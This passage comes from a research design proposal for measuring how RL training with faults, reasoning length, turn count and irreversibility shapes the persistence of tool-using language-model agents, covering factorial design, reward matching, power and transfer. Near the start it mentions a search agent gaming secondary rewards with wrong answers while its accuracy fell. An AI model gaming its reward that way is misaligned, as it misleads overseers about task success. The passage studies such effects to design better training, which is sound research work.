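where $S$ is 1 if the agent completes all three parcels and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of calls. The penalty for calls applies only to successful episodes. If it also applied to failed ones, an agent that was going to fail anyway would learn to quit sooner, and this would happen most where failures were most common. *What Broke & Why* recommends tying secondary rewards to success for another reason. When a search agent could earn them with wrong answers, its reward stayed level while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

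The algorithm should also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would magnify small differences in the number of calls, just as it magnifies small misses of a length target.

### Sixteen cells instead of thirty-two

Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations, or cells. A half-fraction uses 16 of them. If we write each low level as −1 and each high level as +1, we can keep the cells whose five numbers multiply to −1. These are the cell with every factor low, the ten with exactly two factors high and the five with exactly four high. Each factor is then high in eight cells and low in eight, and the other factors are balanced within each group of eight.

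With half the cells missing, the experiment can't tell some effects apart. Its estimate of the interaction between reasoning and turns is really

$$(\text{reasoning} \times \text{turns}) - (\text{randomness} \times \text{failures} \times \text{irreversibility})$$

If both interactions were 5 points, the estimate would be zero. Every interaction between two factors is mixed in this way with the interaction among the other three, and every main effect is mixed with the interaction among the other four. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a "resolution V" design in its engineering handbook because it keeps main effects and two-factor interactions separate from one another.

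The method works if interactions among three or more factors are small. Rocke shows this with a chemical reaction experiment that has data for all 32 runs. The estimated effect of the catalyst was 19.5 using all the runs and 20.5 using half of them, and the same five effects were large in both analyses. The largest interaction among three or more factors was only 2.5.

Nobody knows whether agents are as simple. Reasoning and turns could easily interact, since together they determine the total number of tokens. An agent might also learn to distrust its surroundings only when it meets all three kinds of resistance. If this estimate is large, or is near zero when other evidence suggests an interaction, the experimenter should run the other 16 cells.

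A smaller fraction would require fewer runs but confound more of the effects that matter. In Ho and colleagues' eight cells, two-factor interactions were confounded in pairs. Two of their four additions also relied on the same program to check files, which made their separate effects harder to interpret.

### Matching the reward

All the cells should start from the same model, with the same prior training in tool use. Before the experiment's training begins, the model should also succeed equally often in each cell, though matching the average success rate isn't enough.

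The experimenter has to match the variance of success within each order across cells, because GRPO learns by comparing attempts at the same order. Suppose the untrained model succeeds in half its attempts in each of two cells. In the first, every order is equally hard. In the second, the model succeeds 90% of the time on half the orders and 10% of the time on the rest. The overall variance of success is 0.25 in both cells, but with groups of eight attempts, 99% of groups in the first cell contain both successes and failures, compared with only 57% in the second.

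To match difficulty across cells, the experimenter could generate a large pool of orders, some from catalogues with many similar items, and measure the untrained model's success on each order under each set of conditions. Each cell would then receive orders with the same spread of success rates. But this would give harder catalogues to the cells with reliable tools, so agents in a few cells should train on unmatched orders as a check. All agents should be tested on the same orders.

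### Equal updates, unequal training

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* acknowledges that equal numbers of actions did not mean equal numbers of tasks or tokens, or equal compute. Its smaller models each trained on 800 actions, which made up 200 complete 4-step tasks but only 50 complete 16-step tasks. Its 27-billion-parameter models learned by imitation to complete tasks of 4, 8 or 16 steps, and all received 100 updates. But they trained on about 0.41 million, 0.49 million and 5.2 million tokens respectively, mostly because the 16-step run used 64 examples per update and the others used eight.

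In the depot, episodes average 4,800 tokens in the shortest cells and 30,000 in the longest. If every cell gets the same number of updates and episodes, the longest cells train on about six times as many tokens. No schedule can equalise updates, episodes and tokens all at once, so the experimenter should compare cells with different reasoning lengths and turn counts twice, once after equal updates and once after equal tokens. In a run of 200 updates, the longest cells reach the shortest cells' final token count after 32. If long episodes still increase persistence at that point, the number of tokens trained on can't be the reason.

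This problem doesn't arise for randomness, tool failures and irreversibility. Cells that differ only in these factors have episodes of about the same length, so the experimenter can equalise their updates, episodes and tokens at the same time. Since reasoning length is fixed in every cell, these comparisons give controlled direct effects, not total effects.

### Error wording and agent software

Error messages should mean the same thing in every cell. In the *Demystifying* study, the injected failures returned a message that the tool was "not available", although the next call would usually work. This could train the agent to disregard error messages, as could a permission error that clears on a retry.

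The form of a message also matters. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which investigates why small models repeat calls they have just seen fail, points out that Python's error reports quote the faulty line back to the model. An agent may then copy the line because it has just read it. Replies in the depot should therefore follow one template and never repeat the agent's command.

The software that shows the agent its surroundings can have an even larger effect. In the state-representation study, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on a display that showed only the tables needed for the next step. In all three training runs, the resulting models completed all 50 test tasks with that display and none with a display that showed every table.

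The study also tested recovery in an eight-billion-parameter model. The researchers had the software reject the same call after four correct steps, leaving the model 27 more calls. A model trained on the reduced display but tested on the full one never finished a task and used all 27 calls every time. It had only lost the ability to choose the right action, but counting calls after an error would make it seem extremely persistent. All the cells should therefore use the same display, history-trimming rules and handling of failed calls in both training and testing.

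### Obstacles without a payoff

The 16 cells can show whether training with resistance changes persistence, but not why, because agents in the resistant cells both meet obstacles and earn rewards for overcoming them. A control can separate the effects of obstacles and rewards.

In the control, random outcomes and tool failures are both switched on, but a parcel stops counting towards the reward as soon as either one affects it. The agent sees the same replies and can still deliver the parcel, but delivering it earns no reward and further calls on it carry no penalty. At least one of the three parcels always counts, because faults affect only two of them.

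Persistence therefore neither raises nor lowers reward in the control. GRPO will still reinforce some retries and discourage others by chance, but these changes should roughly cancel out over many updates. If agents in the control still become more persistent than agents that never met obstacles, then exposure alone increases persistence.

Of the 16 cells, four have both randomness and tool failures switched on, and four have both switched off. These two groups have the same settings for reasoning, turns and irreversibility. Running the control with those settings would give three groups that differ only in whether the agents encountered these faults and whether overcoming them was rewarded. The untrained model's success rate needs to be matched again because the control requires fewer deliveries.

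### How small an effect could it detect?

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce quite different agents, so each cell needs several runs. With three per cell, the main experiment has 48. Every main effect compares 24 runs with the other 24. If the standard deviation between runs of the same cell is 8 percentage points, the standard error of a main effect is

$$8\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{24}+\tfrac{1}{24}} \approx 2.3$$

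An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6.5 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. Changing one factor at a time would take 144 runs for the same precision, because the baseline and the five altered cells would each need 24.

Interactions are harder to detect. The effect of tool failures would have to differ by about 13 points between long and short reasoning for the experiment to detect the difference. The control would add 12 runs, three in each of its four cells. Its agents' persistence would have to differ from either comparison group's by about 9 points to be detectable.

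The assumed standard deviation matters a great deal, and published figures vary. *PRIOR* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.1 points in overall accuracy across three runs of a tool-using model, and up to 3.4 points on a single benchmark. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 6.9. *What Broke & Why* uses about 5 points. In the state-representation study, three runs of one setup completed 45, 49 and 35 of 50 tasks, a standard deviation of about 14 points.

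| Standard deviation between runs | Detectable main effect, 48 runs | Detectable main effect, 96 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 8 points | 6.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 14 points | 11.3 points | 8.0 points |

Behaviour may also vary more between runs than accuracy does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, but the fallback rate, a secondary measure, ranged from 3% to 41% across the same runs. Eight points could therefore be too optimistic for a measure such as how often the agent gives up. The experimenter should run one cell several times before deciding how many runs to pay for.

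Three runs would be too few to judge any cell by itself. In *CRAX* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in simulations without language models, the 95% confidence interval around a score was about ±40% of the mean with three runs and ±22% with five. The factorial design is less vulnerable to this problem because it estimates the variation from all 48 runs together, provided that runs vary by similar amounts within each cell.

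More test episodes can't replace more training runs. With 1,000 test episodes per agent, sampling error adds at most about 1.6 points to the standard deviation of each agent's score, and less when scores also vary between runs, so increasing the number to 10,000 would hardly help.

The experimenter should also choose one main measure in advance, such as whether the agent continues after its first obstacle. Testing five factors on four measures makes 20 comparisons, so about one would appear significant by chance even if no factor had an effect. In *What Broke & Why*, the best training method depended on the measure.

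Finally, changes over time can be mistaken for effects of the factors. NIST gives the example of a factory that tests one setting by day and another by night, when the temperature differs. For agents, the equivalent might be a software update halfway through the experiment. *What Broke & Why* describes a result that failed to reproduce because of such an update, not because of the random seed. The experimenter can guard against this by running all 16 cells once, in random order and with the same software versions, before starting the second set of runs.

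### What each explanation predicts

The explanations of persistence predict changes in different cells and different responses. This table gives their predictions for tests that all the agents take after training.

| Explanation | Where behaviour changes | Retries | Workarounds | Giving up on solvable tasks | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning teaches agents to look for alternatives | Cells with 750 tokens per turn | Little change | More | Less | Agents continue longer |
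| Many turns teach agents to keep acting | Cells with about 40 turns | More | Little change | Less | Agents continue longer |
| Meeting obstacles makes agents persist | Cells with faults, and the control | More | More | Less | Agents continue longer |
| Agents learn whatever earned reward | Cells with faults, but not the control | More after temporary faults | More after permanent faults | Less | Agents stop once the evidence is clear |
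| Irreversible steps make agents careful | Cells without recall | Fewer before checking | Little change | Little change | Little change |

More than one explanation could be right, in which case the sizes of the effects matter more than whether they exist. If control agents persisted more than agents that met no faults but less than agents rewarded for overcoming faults, both exposure and reward would have contributed.

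Impossible tasks are especially informative because every cell rewarded agents for reporting them. Every agent should first see the same record of the tool's past performance, as in the proposed test of random failures.

Comparing responses to different faults would show how general the learning is. The robot brings the wrong item and the printer returns a timeout, but both faults require the agent to call again. If agents that trained only with the unreliable robot also retry after timeouts, they have learned more than a reaction to one message. None of these results would distinguish a goal from a habit, so the agents should also take the goal-change tests.

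### Would the results hold outside the depot?

Agents might learn only how this depot works, so the main tests should use environments they haven't seen. One test could keep the depot's structure but change the setting, for example to a lending library. Another could use a command line, with different tools and error messages.

Wang and Ammanabrolu's results suggest that skills transfer, but not completely. An agent they trained on games with two rooms and four-step quests succeeded in 51% of games with eight rooms, up from 7% before training. In games with twice as many rooms, objects and steps, it succeeded only 12% of the time, while an agent trained on those games reached 59%. These were all versions of the same game, so transfer to a command line could be much weaker.

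An agent that gives up in a new environment may not know how to act there. Each agent should therefore also attempt the new tasks without faults. If agents from two cells do equally well without faults but respond differently when faults occur, a difference in basic skill is a less likely explanation.

### Cost and model size

With 200 updates of 128 episodes each, the main experiment and the control would together generate about 23 billion tokens. This looks feasible for a well-equipped laboratory if the model has a few billion parameters, but less so if it is larger. *What Broke & Why* describes a typical published run with a 32-billion-parameter model as taking two weeks on dozens of graphics cards. Sixty such runs, one after another, would take more than two years on the same cards.

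The experimenter could start with one run per cell, which would detect main effects of about 11 points if the standard deviation were known from a pilot to be 8. Depending on the results, the next step could be to repeat the same cells for more precise estimates or to run the missing 16 cells, which is the only way to separate a two-factor interaction from the three-factor interaction mixed with it.

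Small models may not be good stand-ins for large ones, however. Some of them repeat failed calls by copying, so a high retry rate may mean something different in a small model than in a large one. The same tasks can also give a small model less training signal. On Wang and Ammanabrolu's harder games, a 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 1% and a seven-billion-parameter model with 28%. With GRPO and groups of eight, about 8% of the smaller model's groups would contain both successes and failures, compared with 93% of the larger model's. Unless the experimenter adjusted the difficulty for each model, an effect of model size could be mistaken for a difference in what the models learn from resistance.

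A reasonable compromise is to run the full design on a small model and repeat only the decisive comparison on a large one. This comparison would train agents with no faults, with faults they earn reward for overcoming, and with faults that never earn them reward. With five runs of each, 15 in total, and a standard deviation of 8 points, it could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so it would be worth running only if the small model had shown a large effect.
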